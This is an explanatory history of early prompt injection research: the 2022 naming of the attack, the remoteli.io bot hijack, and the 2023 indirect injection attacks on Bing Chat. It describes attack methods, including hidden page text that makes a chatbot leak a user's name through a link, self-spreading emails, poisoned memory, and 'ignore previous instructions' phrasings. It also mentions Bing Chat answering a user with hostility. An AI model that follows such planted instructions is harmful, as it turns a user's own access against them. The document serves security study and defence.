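# How informal proof-of-concept demos shaped early awareness of LLM agent security

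## What was being demonstrated, and how influence can be traced

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker supplies text that the software is meant to treat as data, such as a web page to summarise or an email to answer, and the model follows it as an instruction. The consequences are worst for LLM agents, which are models connected to tools that let them read a user's files, send email or make purchases.

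People first learned much of what they knew about the attack from outside the academic literature. Between 2022 and 2024, developers and security researchers posted working examples as tweets, blog posts, videos, code repositories and bug reports, often before a paper covered the same material. Vendors have since changed their products, universities have built test suites and government agencies have issued guidance. Some of that work was a direct response to the posts, but some might have happened without them, and telling which is which requires records such as credits, citations and repair notices.

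### One stream of text

An LLM continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from everything so far. To build a translation service on an LLM, a developer writes an instruction to translate whatever follows, and the program adds the customer's text to the end. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the post that gave the attack its name, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) pointed out that a customer can include instructions that contradict the developer's, and the model may well follow the customer's instead.

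Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into a form field, and a careless program pastes it into its own command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with blanks in it and the values separately, so the database engine never treats a value as a command. Willison hoped for a language model with similarly separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader, Niel Thiart, replied that one of OpenAI's models already took "instruction" and "input" separately, and that injections placed in the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that this fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

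Unlike a database, an LLM has no separate machinery for commands and values. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that "there is only ever 'next token'". The big vendors put markers around the developer's text, the user's text and anything a tool brings back, and they train the model to give the first two more authority than the third. But the markers are also tokens in the same stream.

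Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal representations of several models and found that the style of a text affects how a model represents its source more than the label marking that source does. Text that sounds like a user's request is represented as one, even when it is labelled as web page content. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the distinction between instructions and data into the network itself, by giving a token a different internal representation depending on which it belongs to, because fine-tuning a standard architecture does not enforce any separation.

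### An inbox, step by step

An assistant might have access to one person's email. Its developer has written standing instructions that explain the job and list two tools, one that fetches messages and one that sends them. The model itself only writes text. To use a tool, it writes a line in an agreed format, and an ordinary program detects the line and carries it out.

1. The user asks for a summary of unread mail. The program passes the standing instructions and the request to the model, which writes a line calling the fetching tool.
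2. The program fetches six messages, pastes their full text into the input beneath the request, and runs the model again.
3. Five of the messages are ordinary. The sixth comes from a stranger and contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, telling it to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.
4. The model now has two plausible ways to continue. It can write the summary, perhaps mentioning the odd request, or it can write a line that calls the sending tool.
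5. If it writes the second, the program obeys. The documents leave from the user's own account, with the user's own permissions.

The attacker needed only the user's email address, not a stolen password or malware, which is why Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls an email tool a perfect source of untrusted content. Security engineers have long called this situation a confused deputy, in which a program with high privileges makes a request on behalf of someone with few. David C objects to treating it as an ordinary case because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas an LLM is "inherently confusable", so a designer has to limit what it can do.

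The example is barely hypothetical. In March 2023 the developer Justin Alvey showed a prototype that read and answered email by voice, and Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, asked what it would do with a hostile message. Willison argued that tricking a translation bot into talking like a pirate is a curiosity, but that the same weakness is dangerous in a program with tools. The tax documents in the example come from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which also describes a working attack on the company's own browser agent. In that attack, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email during the task and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

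An obvious precaution is to show the user each outgoing message and wait for approval before sending it. Willison recommended this in 2023, but noted that an attacker can look for ways to extract data that don't look like sending anything, such as a link with private data in its address that leaks the data when the user clicks it.

### Who attacks, and whom it hurts

The inbox attack is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker does not interact with the application, and the person using it is the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and classified the ways to deliver an injected prompt. An attacker can leave the prompt on a web page for a search tool to retrieve, or send it by email. The attack can also have two stages, in which a short instruction makes the model fetch a longer one. Another route is harder to categorize because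 the victim delivers the prompt, by copying a passage from the attacker's website and pasting it into a chatbot without knowing that it contains one.

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and the harm falls on whoever runs the application. Their hidden instructions may leak, or their public bot may post something absurd under the company's name. The damage is usually limited to this unless the program can act on other people's data or accounts. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that indirect injection scales differently, because one poisoned page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it. An indirect injection that makes an agent take actions its user did not ask for is usually called agent hijacking, the term used in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center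 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to break its own safety rules, for example to explain how to make a drug. The user is the attacker here too, but the target is the training that the model's maker gave it, and the harm falls on the maker's reputation and on anyone the user then turns the output against. A jailbreak doesn't require a developer's prompt or a stranger's email. People still confuse it with prompt injection. In March 2024, Willison (2024) complained of seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. His test, preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that an attack isn't prompt injection if nothing joins trusted text to untrusted text. The distinction matters in practice because a model can refuse every forbidden topic and still forward the tax documents, as sending email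 is something its owner wants it to do.

The assistants that people attacked in 2022 and 2023 were far easier targets than the models of 2026, though vendors have made more progress against direct attacks than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by an automated attacker, but on 3.77% of indirect ones. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the odds of a real breach. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better still on browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browsing scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the model's predecessor.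 In September 2026 Anthropic called a later model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust to date on an external test of indirect injection.

### Demonstrations and papers

An informal demonstration is a working example first published as a post, video, repository or bug report. A formal paper is a preprint or peer-reviewed article with a stated method. The distinction is where the work was first published, though the contents also tend to differ.

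A typical demonstration names a product, gives the text that worked and shows a screenshot or recording of the result. Because the product is live, readers can try the attack themselves, so it can't be dismissed as theoretical. But the demonstration seldom reports how often the attack succeeds. SQL injection has the same result every time, while an LLM may resist a prompt one day and follow it the next, so a screenshot could show a success on the first attempt or the thirtieth. The vendor may also have changed the model by the time anyone checks.

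A formal paper normally begins with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they control and what they want. It then describes a procedure and reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. These rates let researchers compare attacks, as CAISI's evaluation did. Its staff used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack channel and a bank. Each scenario gives the agent a legitimate task and hides a malicious one in the data the agent reads while doing it. In the workspace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks that red-teamers (people paid to play the attacker) developed for that model raised the rate to 81%.

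CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times for five malicious tasks, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Testing each attack only once would therefore have understated the danger from an attacker who can try again. Screenshots could not have established any of these numbers. However, the offices and banks were simulated, and rates measured in a simulation do not carry over to a particular product with its own filters and permissions.

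CAISI published all this as a technical blog, so where a work was published is at best a rough guide to its rigour. Other works combine a paper with informal demos. Greshake and colleagues, for example, released their paper with a repository of demonstrations, some of them against Microsoft's Bing Chat. When a vendor or researcher responded to that work, it is often impossible to tell whether the paper or the demonstrations persuaded them.

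### What counts as a trace of influence

If a post appears in March and a fix follows in April, the timing alone doesn't show that the post led to the fix. The vendor may have found the flaw independently, and several people may have had the same idea at once. Willison's September 2022 post, for example, already linked to a very recent academic paper on the same weakness. A claim of influence needs evidence connecting the two events, which five kinds of record can provide.

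The most tangible evidence of influence is a dated fix. If a published attack stops working and the vendor says why, the link is about as strong as it can be. Without the stated reason, timing can mislead. In October 2025 the security team at Brave, which makes a web browser, published attacks on other companies' browser agents (Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). In December OpenAI shipped a security update for its own agent, and a reader who knew only the two dates might have assumed that Brave's work prompted it. OpenAI attributed the update to attacks that its internal automated red-teaming had found. OpenAI has some interest in having found its flaws first, but its account is still better evidence than timing alone. Even a well-documented fix shows only that one route of attack was closed, and the underlying model may be as easy to confuse as before.

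Named credit ties a person to a result. David C's post ends by thanking Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has published many attacks on AI assistants, "for discussions on this blog". This shows that the two talked before the NCSC published the post, but not which ideas came from whom or whether the conversation changed the post. A credit in a vendor's security notice is usually more useful because it ties a name to one flaw.

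Some citations are better evidence of influence than others. David C links to Willison's 2022 post, and to one by the security firm Preamble, for the history of the term, which shows little more than awareness of them. Later in the same post, David C adopts a design rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. In this case, the source contributed to the argument. Greshake and colleagues likewise cite an earlier informal exploit as an instance of the copy-and-paste route, so a demonstration supplied part of their classification. But a citation cannot show that the author would have missed the point without it.

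Exact wording is the best evidence of influence. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes prompt injection as arising where a system lacks "a clear separation between trusted internal instructions and untrusted external data". CAISI had used the same words to describe agent hijacking, and a footnote credits it. A borrowed term is also easy to find, but it is weaker evidence and easy to overrate. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, the OWASP list of top risks for LLM applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, two of the field's standard references, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. They use Willison's term without his distinction between the two attacks, so the term alone is poor evidence that his argument was adopted with it.

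Testimony, from interviews or first-person accounts, is the only one of the five that can reveal people's reasons. Sander Schulhoff, lead author of a paper on HackAPrompt, a public prompt-hacking contest, describes in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* how a discussion on X changed his mind about the definitions of the two terms. The discussion began when Riley Goodside, whose examples had prompted Willison's 2022 post, showed an attack using invisible text, and Willison and Greshake joined in. Testimony can be unreliable because people misremember events and like to tell tidy stories about themselves. Schulhoff's account is more credible than most because he credits others and admits he changed his mind, and because anyone can compare the definitions before and after. A demonstrator's own belief that a post forced a vendor to act deserves more suspicion, at least until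 the vendor or a dated record confirms it.

These records are biased towards papers. Researchers are expected to cite other papers, but nobody is expected to cite a tweet. A vendor can also fix a privately reported flaw without crediting anyone. The absence of a trace is therefore weaker evidence against a blog post's influence than against a paper's, though it is not evidence that the post was influential.

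## The first demonstrations and the naming of prompt injection, 2022

In early May 2022, staff at Preamble, an AI security start-up in Pittsburgh, were testing GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold to developers. They gave it a list of sentences to mark true or false, then added a line telling it to disregard its instructions and mark a sentence about a banana false, which it did. In another early test, the model ignored its instructions and wrote a hateful story. Jeremy McHugh, the company's chief executive, describes both tests in Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026). Over the next few months, Preamble described the flaw in a preprint, and others did so in tweets and a blog post.

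### Preamble's private report

Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble emailed OpenAI about the flaw on 3 May. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May. In a patent application, McHugh called the flaw "command injection" because it resembled older attacks in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command.

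Security researchers often practise coordinated disclosure, reporting a flaw privately and publishing once the vendor has fixed it or a deadline has passed. McHugh writes that Preamble decided not to share its methods because the attack was so simple and effective. Preamble also hoped to profit from the discovery, and filed for patents on defences, including one that separated trusted tokens from untrusted ones. Its published record includes OpenAI's acknowledgement of the report but no evidence of a fix, and the same kind of attack still worked on GPT-3 in September. OpenAI may still have taken the report seriously, since nobody had a reliable fix.

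McHugh thinks the flaw was only a few months old when Preamble found it. In January 2022 OpenAI had released InstructGPT, models trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Earlier models only continued text, so in McHugh's view they had no rules to override. That is probably too strong, because *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), a post for the security consultancy NCC Group, showed how to hijack a prompt that contains only examples of a task and no instructions. The attacker adds examples of a different task, and the model continues the new pattern. But instruction training did make the attack much easier to express, since one plain sentence was now enough.

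That may be why someone else had the idea within ten days of Preamble's email. On 13 May, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether one could do something like SQL injection to services built on GPT-3, "like, a prompt-injection attack", and get the model to repeat its original instructions. Willison later credited this user with coining the term four months before he did.

### The preprint of 5 September

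Preamble stopped keeping the attack secret before it became famous. Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) described it, including the wording they had used, in a preprint on 5 September, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*. Preamble paid for the work and employed seven of the eight authors.

Branch and colleagues wrote 40 prompts that asked a model to classify something, then added a sentence telling it to ignore the request and give a particular wrong answer. Their evidence for GPT-3 is a single screenshot, in which the model gave the wrong answer a probability nearly 14 percentage points higher than the right one. They measured the attack on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, smaller models that fill in a missing word. After checking the outputs by hand, they reported an "injection accuracy" of 42.5% for BERT and 67.5% for each of the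 other two.

They also tested whether automatic checks would detect the attack. They compared outputs from before and after it using BLEU, a standard measure of how closely two texts match, and the average scores were above 0.98 out of 1. The scores were high because only a word or so had changed, even though that word reversed the meaning. A company that monitored its system with such scores could miss the attack.

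These results are weaker evidence about prompt injection than the percentages suggest. Nobody had trained BERT or related models to follow instructions, so they may have given the wrong answer partly because the word for it appeared in the text. For GPT-3, the model that developers were building products on, the paper provided about as much evidence as a tweet could.

### Ten days on Twitter

On 11 September Riley Goodside, a data scientist at Copy.ai, posted several examples on Twitter. In the first, GPT-3 had instructions to translate some English text into French, but the text included a command to ignore those instructions and produce a taunt, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then rewrote the instructions to warn the model that the text might contain tricks and that it must not obey them, but it produced the taunt again.

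Other people started working on the problem within a day. Goodside suggested a stricter format that put the untrusted text inside quotation marks, and Brian Mastenbrook got around it with text that looked like one finished translation followed by a new task. Others proposed using a second AI prompt to detect attacks. Marco Buono wrote an input that hijacked the translation and instructed the detector to report that nothing was wrong. Willison collected these exchanges in the 12 September post where he named the attack.

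Willison added his own demonstration, in which GPT-3 printed its instructions along with the translation. He thought a start-up's carefully written prompt might be its most valuable secret, so the demonstration gave companies a reason to care about what had seemed like a harmless trick.

On 15 September, Twitter users found a live target for prompt injection. Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to people who mentioned remote work. By putting new instructions in their tweets, users got the bot to accuse a US senator of being a serial killer (Willison, *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, 2022), claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster (Gizmodo) and write haiku about pigeons (Janelle Shane, AI Weirdness). One user got it to reveal its instructions, which were to respond "with a positive attitude towards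 remote work in the 'we' form". *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (Ars Technica, 2022) reported that hundreds of people tried the attack before the bot shut down.

The tweets and the hijacked bot also led Preamble to publish its report, by Cefalu's own account. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, covered prompt injection on the blog Schneier on Security (2022), and a reader quoted his remark that it was "an interesting attack I had not previously considered". Cefalu replied in the comments on 23 September that he was releasing the May disclosure because of the month's news and because people had now used the attack in the wild. (Preamble's own page gives the date as 22 September.)

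### Why the public version spread

Goodside's example fit in a tweet, and anyone with access to GPT-3 could repeat it. Software exploits usually require some programming, but Willison noted that week that people could carry out this one by typing plain English and adapting examples they had seen work for others. The Decoder also told readers that the hack was easy to copy and took no programming knowledge. People could then attack the remoteli.io bot without even a GPT-3 account, just by tweeting, and everyone could see its reply.

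The name made the attack easier to discuss. Goodside had described "malicious inputs that order the model to ignore its previous directions", which is accurate but awkward to repeat. Branch and colleagues had classed the same attack as "handcrafted adversarial examples", a phrase that already covered many other attacks on machine learning. "Prompt injection" was short, and any web developer could guess roughly what it meant. Ars Technica used the term in a headline within days of Willison's post.

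| Date in 2022 | What appeared | Audience | Working example | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Preamble's report | OpenAI | Yes | "Command injection" |
| 13 May | @himbodhisattva's tweet | Public | No, a question | "Prompt-injection attack" |
| 5 September | Preprint by Branch and colleagues | Public | Yes | "Handcrafted adversarial examples" |
| 11 September | Goodside's tweets | Public | Yes | None |
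| 12 September | Willison's post | Public | Yes | "Prompt injection" |
| 15 September | Hijacking of the remoteli.io bot | Public | Yes, on a live service | "Prompt injection", in press coverage |

Preamble was first by four months, but its report was confidential, so hardly anyone outside the company and OpenAI could have known. The report's lack of public influence is therefore no sign of failure, and it is weak evidence that publicity mattered more than priority. The report was intended for OpenAI, and what OpenAI did with it internally is not on record.

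The preprint and the May tweet are fairer comparisons because both were public. The tweet had the name and the SQL analogy but no demonstration, and Willison seems to have arrived at the same term independently. The preprint had a demonstration, but its title was obscure and it gave the attack no memorable name. Willison added a link to it after a reader of the forum Hacker News mentioned it, so the paper reached him through discussion of the tweets. Both cases suggest that being public was not enough, and that a working example and a good name drew more attention together than either had alone. But the preprint had less than a week to find readers before Goodside posted, and Goodside may have had more followers, so two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

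Publicity reached people the private report could not have helped, such as whoever built the remoteli.io bot, who had no way to learn from an email to OpenAI. Confidentiality normally protects users while the vendor prepares a repair, but here no repair was coming and developers went on building vulnerable products. But McHugh points out that the models of 2022 had no tools, memory or internet access, so a few months of silence probably did users little harm. Public disclosure didn't produce a repair either, and Selvi reproduced Goodside's example on GPT-3 in December.

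Being first affected who got credit for the discovery, but not consistently. Ars Technica wrote that Preamble had published the discovery first and that Goodside had then brought it wide attention. The Register, in a story listed in the AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks*, called Goodside the discoverer. Selvi credited Cefalu with the first report and wrote that it stayed confidential until Goodside released it, which makes two independent discoveries sound like one. In a short history on Learn Prompting, Sander Schulhoff credited both and judged that Preamble was probably first. Preamble's preprint and its decision to open its files in September gave these writers something to cite besides the company's own word.

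### Measuring the attack

By the end of the year, researchers had begun to measure how often attacks succeeded instead of relying on screenshots. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) presented a tool called PromptInject in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, a paper at a machine learning safety workshop. The tool assembles attacks from interchangeable parts, so a researcher can change one part and measure the effect on the success rate. They studied two attacks. In goal hijacking, the attacker redirects the model from its task to another one, such as printing a chosen phrase. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to reveal its instructions.

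Perez and Ribeiro reported that, across 35 application prompts, goal hijacking succeeded up to 58.6% of the time and prompt leaking 23.6%. The gap was useful to developers because both attacks looked equally easy on Twitter. Their paper won the workshop's best paper award.

Both attacks had already appeared in September, the first in Goodside's tweets and the second in Willison's post and on the remoteli.io bot. The tool's name contains the term Willison had popularised two months earlier. The shared term is weak evidence of influence, since Perez and Ribeiro might well have studied the same attacks anyway, but their field clearly had a name by then.

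Selvi's post of 5 December was less systematic but more practical. He tried six phrasings against Goodside's translation prompt. Four worked, and GPT-3 translated the other two into French. All four successful phrasings contained the word "translate", and Selvi suggested that an attack has to connect somehow with the instructions it is meant to displace. He also advised testers to repeat an attack several times before giving up, because the same text can fail once and then succeed.

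The remoteli.io bot was no longer available, so Selvi rebuilt it from the instructions it had leaked during the September prank. He then used the same method on a prompt for detecting hate speech, where a hostile message could include an instruction to classify it as harmless. On a forum that relied on such a filter, the attack would let abuse through, which is more serious than an embarrassing tweet. Preamble now recommends Selvi's post as the definitive guide to prompt injection, ahead of its own material.

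### What the SQL analogy taught, and where it failed

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. Web developers had spent years learning not to paste a stranger's text into a database command, and the name helped them see that pasting it beneath a prompt was the same mistake. Willison told Ars Technica that the exploit is present whenever software starts with fixed instructions and "then appends input provided by a user". His description placed the fault in how people built the application. A developer who saw only a rude tweet might have tried to fix the problem by blocking rude words.

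Coverage for technical readers made the same comparison. Hackaday introduced the attack as untrusted input that a program treats as an instruction, "SQL injection in a nutshell". On Schneier's blog, one reader compared the attack to macros, the small programs that attackers hide in Word documents. David Leppik replied that with GPT-3 there was no way to turn the macros off. Another regular commenter, Clive Robinson, connected the attack to sending control signals down the same channel as data, a problem engineers had known about since the 1960s. Cefalu agreed, and was trying to popularise the phrase "Harvard Architecture Language Model", after a computer design that keeps instructions and data in separate memories.

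The programmer Glyph pointed out a weakness in the analogy with SQL injection almost immediately. In a tweet that Willison reproduced on 16 September, Glyph objected that defences against SQL injection work by correcting a mistake in syntax, whereas a prompt has no formal syntax and so no mistake to correct. In the same post, Willison admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

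The caveat spread less widely than the name. Three years later, David C of the NCSC wrote that many security professionals with web experience still assumed prompt injection and SQL injection were conceptually similar. He called the comparison dangerous because people who expect a complete fix may deploy systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The NCSC had itself encouraged the comparison two years earlier, when it suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

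The history of SQL injection is still a good warning about careless adoption of AI, even though its cure does not work for prompt injection. SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add AI to most of their applications.

Another objection, from Brodt and colleagues, is that the analogy with SQL injection makes prompt injection sound too mild. They say SQL injection affects a database, involves only text and gives the same result each time, while prompt injection can arrive in images or audio, has varying results, and can do damage through anything the application has permission to do. They think it has more in common with script injection, in which an attacker's code runs inside an application, and they prefer to treat the later attacks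 as a kind of malware.

The argument about severity holds for agents, but didn't in 2022. One Hackaday reader thought the new attack was much less serious than SQL injection because it affected only the current user's session. Ars Technica thought it might mostly make a bot or the company behind it look foolish. Both judgments were reasonable for a bot that could only tweet. The comparison changed because developers connected models to email, files and payments. Brodt and colleagues may also understate the severity of SQL injection, which David C notes can let an attacker run code as the database server.

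The link between the SQL injection analogy and the belief that a sufficiently accurate classifier could solve the problem is less convincing. The analogy implies the opposite, and Willison used it in September 2022 to argue that a defence which works 99% of the time is inadequate, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Developers who trusted filters were ignoring the comparison, at least as he meant it.

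McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, concludes that the analogy is useful for describing an attack but a poor guide to stopping one. That seems right, because the analogy identifies the dangerous step, joining trusted text to untrusted text, but wrongly implies that this step can be made safe.

### Confusion with jailbreaks

The early demonstrations also help explain why people confused prompt injection with jailbreaking. Two of Preamble's tests began with an order to ignore earlier instructions, but the banana test overrode a developer's task, while the prompt for a hateful story was closer to a jailbreak. The remoteli.io replies were similarly ambiguous, because a threat against the president required the bot both to abandon its job and to write something a safety-trained model should refuse.

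When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people could try such tricks in a chat window, and jailbreaks spread widely on online forums. These users saw only their own exchange with the model, without a developer's prompt or text from a third party. Telling the model to ignore earlier instructions looked like the same attack whether it broke an application or got around the model's training.

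Willison based his March 2024 correction on the analogy with SQL injection. maxime.sh quotes him as saying that he chose the name because an application joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt, just as a carelessly written program does with a database query. A jailbreak involves no such joining, so the analogy turned out to be the clearest way to distinguish the two attacks, although it had misled people about how to fix prompt injection.

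One attack can include both prompt injection and jailbreaking. Brodt and colleagues treat injection as the step that gets hostile text into the model's input, and jailbreaking as a later step that is needed only if the model would otherwise refuse.

The correction had mixed success. Schulhoff had changed his definitions a month before it, but the 2025 edition of the OWASP list still classed jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. McHugh does much the same in 2026. He records whether an attack defeats a model's safety training or abuses permissions the model already has, which preserves most of the distinction Willison wanted, but he treats jailbreaks as a simpler case within his model of prompt injection. Preamble had used the idea in a similar way in May 2022, when it counted a hateful story and a mislabelled banana as the same discovery.

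## Bing Chat in early 2023: a repository and a paper released together

The bots that people hijacked in 2022 read only what somebody typed or tweeted at them. Microsoft's new Bing, announced on 7 February 2023, included a chatbot that searched the web and answered from the pages it found, so anyone who could publish a page could give it text to read. By 1 March a research team in Germany had released code, a preprint and a working attack on Bing Chat. The work is hard to classify as a demonstration or a paper because the preprint led to the attack on Bing, which then changed the paper.

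### The Sydney leaks

The first attack on Bing Chat came one day after its launch. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reports that on 8 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to print its hidden instructions, which gave it the codename Sydney and told it not to disclose that name. The next day another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same instructions by posing as an OpenAI developer. A model asked for its instructions may invent some, but two different tricks are unlikely to produce the same invention, so the second leak was evidence that the instructions were real. Liu's original prompt had stopped working by 10 February, but he soon found another method that worked. On 14 February Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were genuine.

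It was less clear whether the leaks were complete. In *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the leaked prompts fake, then weakened the claim to say that they were neither entirely real nor complete. Another commenter had reproduced the text many times and noticed that it changed when Microsoft updated Bing, as a real prompt would.

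These direct injections mainly embarrassed Microsoft. An accident that followed was more like the attacks to come. Von Hagen had posted the rules on Twitter, and Bing Chat found the tweets and produced a hostile reply that ranked its rules above not harming him. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #1*, thought this exchange could be said to have "started it all". Willison, in *Notes from Bing Chat*, also lists an Ars Technica headline of 14 February about the chatbot losing its mind when fed one of the site's own articles. Text on the web was changing how the chatbot treated its users, even though nobody had written those pages as an attack.

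### The preprint and its mock assistant

Kai Greshake, a security researcher at Sequire Technology and a student at Saarland University, created a GitHub repository for the team's code on 19 February, and the preprint followed on 23 February. The creation date doesn't show when the repository became public or what it contained that day, so the code may not have been available before the preprint. Greshake (2023) describes the code in *New ways of breaking app-integrated LLMs* as a proof of concept for the paper's findings, so the team evidently considered the two one piece of work.

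The team did not yet have access to Bing Chat and built their own assistant from GPT-3 and LangChain, a library that connects models to tools. They gave it different combinations of web search, a page viewer, stored notes and email. They wrote in the preprint that they could not check whether existing products were vulnerable. They did test one, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and found that a comment in one open file could alter its suggestions in another. The effect was much weaker in larger projects.

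In one demonstration, a user asks the assistant when Albert Einstein was born. The assistant's search tool returns a Wikipedia article in which the researchers have placed a comment that ordinary readers would not see. The comment contains an instruction to search for a code word. That search returns a second set of instructions, which could be of any length, and the assistant then gives Einstein's birthday in the voice of a pirate. The planted text made up only 1.8% of the model's input, showing that a short instruction can work even in a long page.

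Other demonstrations showed how an attack could persist or spread. In one, the assistant saved a malicious instruction in its notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until a user asked about the last conversation. It then read the notes and followed the instruction again. In another, an email told the assistant to send the same message to everyone in the address book, and it did, so the message could spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. The researchers also tried to make a compromised assistant keep fetching new instructions from an attacker's server. GPT-3 had trouble doing this over several exchanges, but the researchers expected better models to manage it.

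By May, the researchers had rebuilt the assistant on GPT-4. When asked about a website on birds, it fetched the attacker's instructions before answering, despite a warning in its standing instructions to avoid prompt injections. The researchers passed emails and fetched pages to GPT-4 as system messages, which developers normally use for their own instructions. The attacks may therefore have worked more easily than they would have in a product that labelled such text as coming from an outside source.

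### The attack on Bing Chat

Greshake told Vice, for its article *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, that the team got access to Bing Chat only after releasing the preprint. The chatbot also appeared in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read the open page if the user gave permission.

Greshake posted a demonstration online that showed a conversation in that sidebar beside a prepared web page. The page contained text in font size zero, which the chatbot could read but people could not see. The text instructed Bing Chat to secretly find out the user's name and put it in a link's address, so that clicking the link would send the name to the attacker. The user only had to chat while the page was open, without asking about it. Bing Chat also talked like a pirate, which was optional but made the takeover easy to see. Vice described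 other examples in which the chatbot asked for credit card details on the pretext of placing an order.

*Compromising LLMs* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the team's slides for the Black Hat security conference that August, describes the attacks as "speculative" when the preprint came out. According to the slides, the team informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security once the attacks had worked on Bing as predicted. The slides give no dates, but the demonstration was circulating by 1 March, six days after the preprint, so Microsoft can have had no more than six days' notice of the Bing results. Preamble, by contrast, had kept quiet for months in 2022. The German team argued in the revised paper that users needed to know about the risk because a clear-cut defence would be hard to find and companies were releasing products quickly.

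Microsoft told Vice that it was taking "appropriate action" and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. By 21 March Bing Chat had stopped reading pages hosted on github.io, the domain where the demonstration was. Greshake reported the change in an essay that day but could not explain it. It was probably a response to the demonstration, because it affected the same domain; the timing alone would not make that likely. The block was very narrow, and in *The Dark Side of LLMs* Greshake invited readers to download a page that jailbroke Bing Chat and open it from their own computer, where the block did not apply.

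### The revised paper and its six threats

The team published a revised paper on 5 May, with a new title that reflected their access to Bing, a real product they could now report on. The repository still lists the preprint as *More than you've asked for*, an analysis of "novel prompt injection threats". The new subtitle began "Compromising Real-World LLM-Integrated Applications". The team also sorted the possible harms into six categories based on ideas from computer security.

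| Threat | What the team demonstrated | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot coaxes out a user's name and puts it in a link | Bing Chat |
| Fraud | It announces a fake gift card and asks the user to log in | Bing Chat |
| Malware | It slips an attacker's link in among real search results | Bing Chat |
| | An email copies itself to every contact | Mock assistant |
| Intrusion | The assistant takes orders from a remote server, or stays compromised after a reset | Mock assistant |
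| | A planted comment changes suggested code | GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | The chatbot gives false summaries, hides a news source or promotes a brand | Bing Chat |
| Availability | It wastes time on pointless tasks or corrupts its own searches | Bing Chat |

Users would have the most trouble noticing the manipulation attacks. The researchers asked Bing Chat how Donald Trump had handled COVID-19 while a hidden text described the user as either liberal or conservative. The chatbot condemned Trump's record for the liberal user and praised it for the conservative one, with citations both times. Another hidden text told it to suppress the New York Times. When asked about the newspaper, Bing Chat called it untrustworthy and ran searches to support the claim, so the planted instruction affected its later searches as well as its answers. In one session it cited an article about the newspaper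 losing its verification badge on Twitter.

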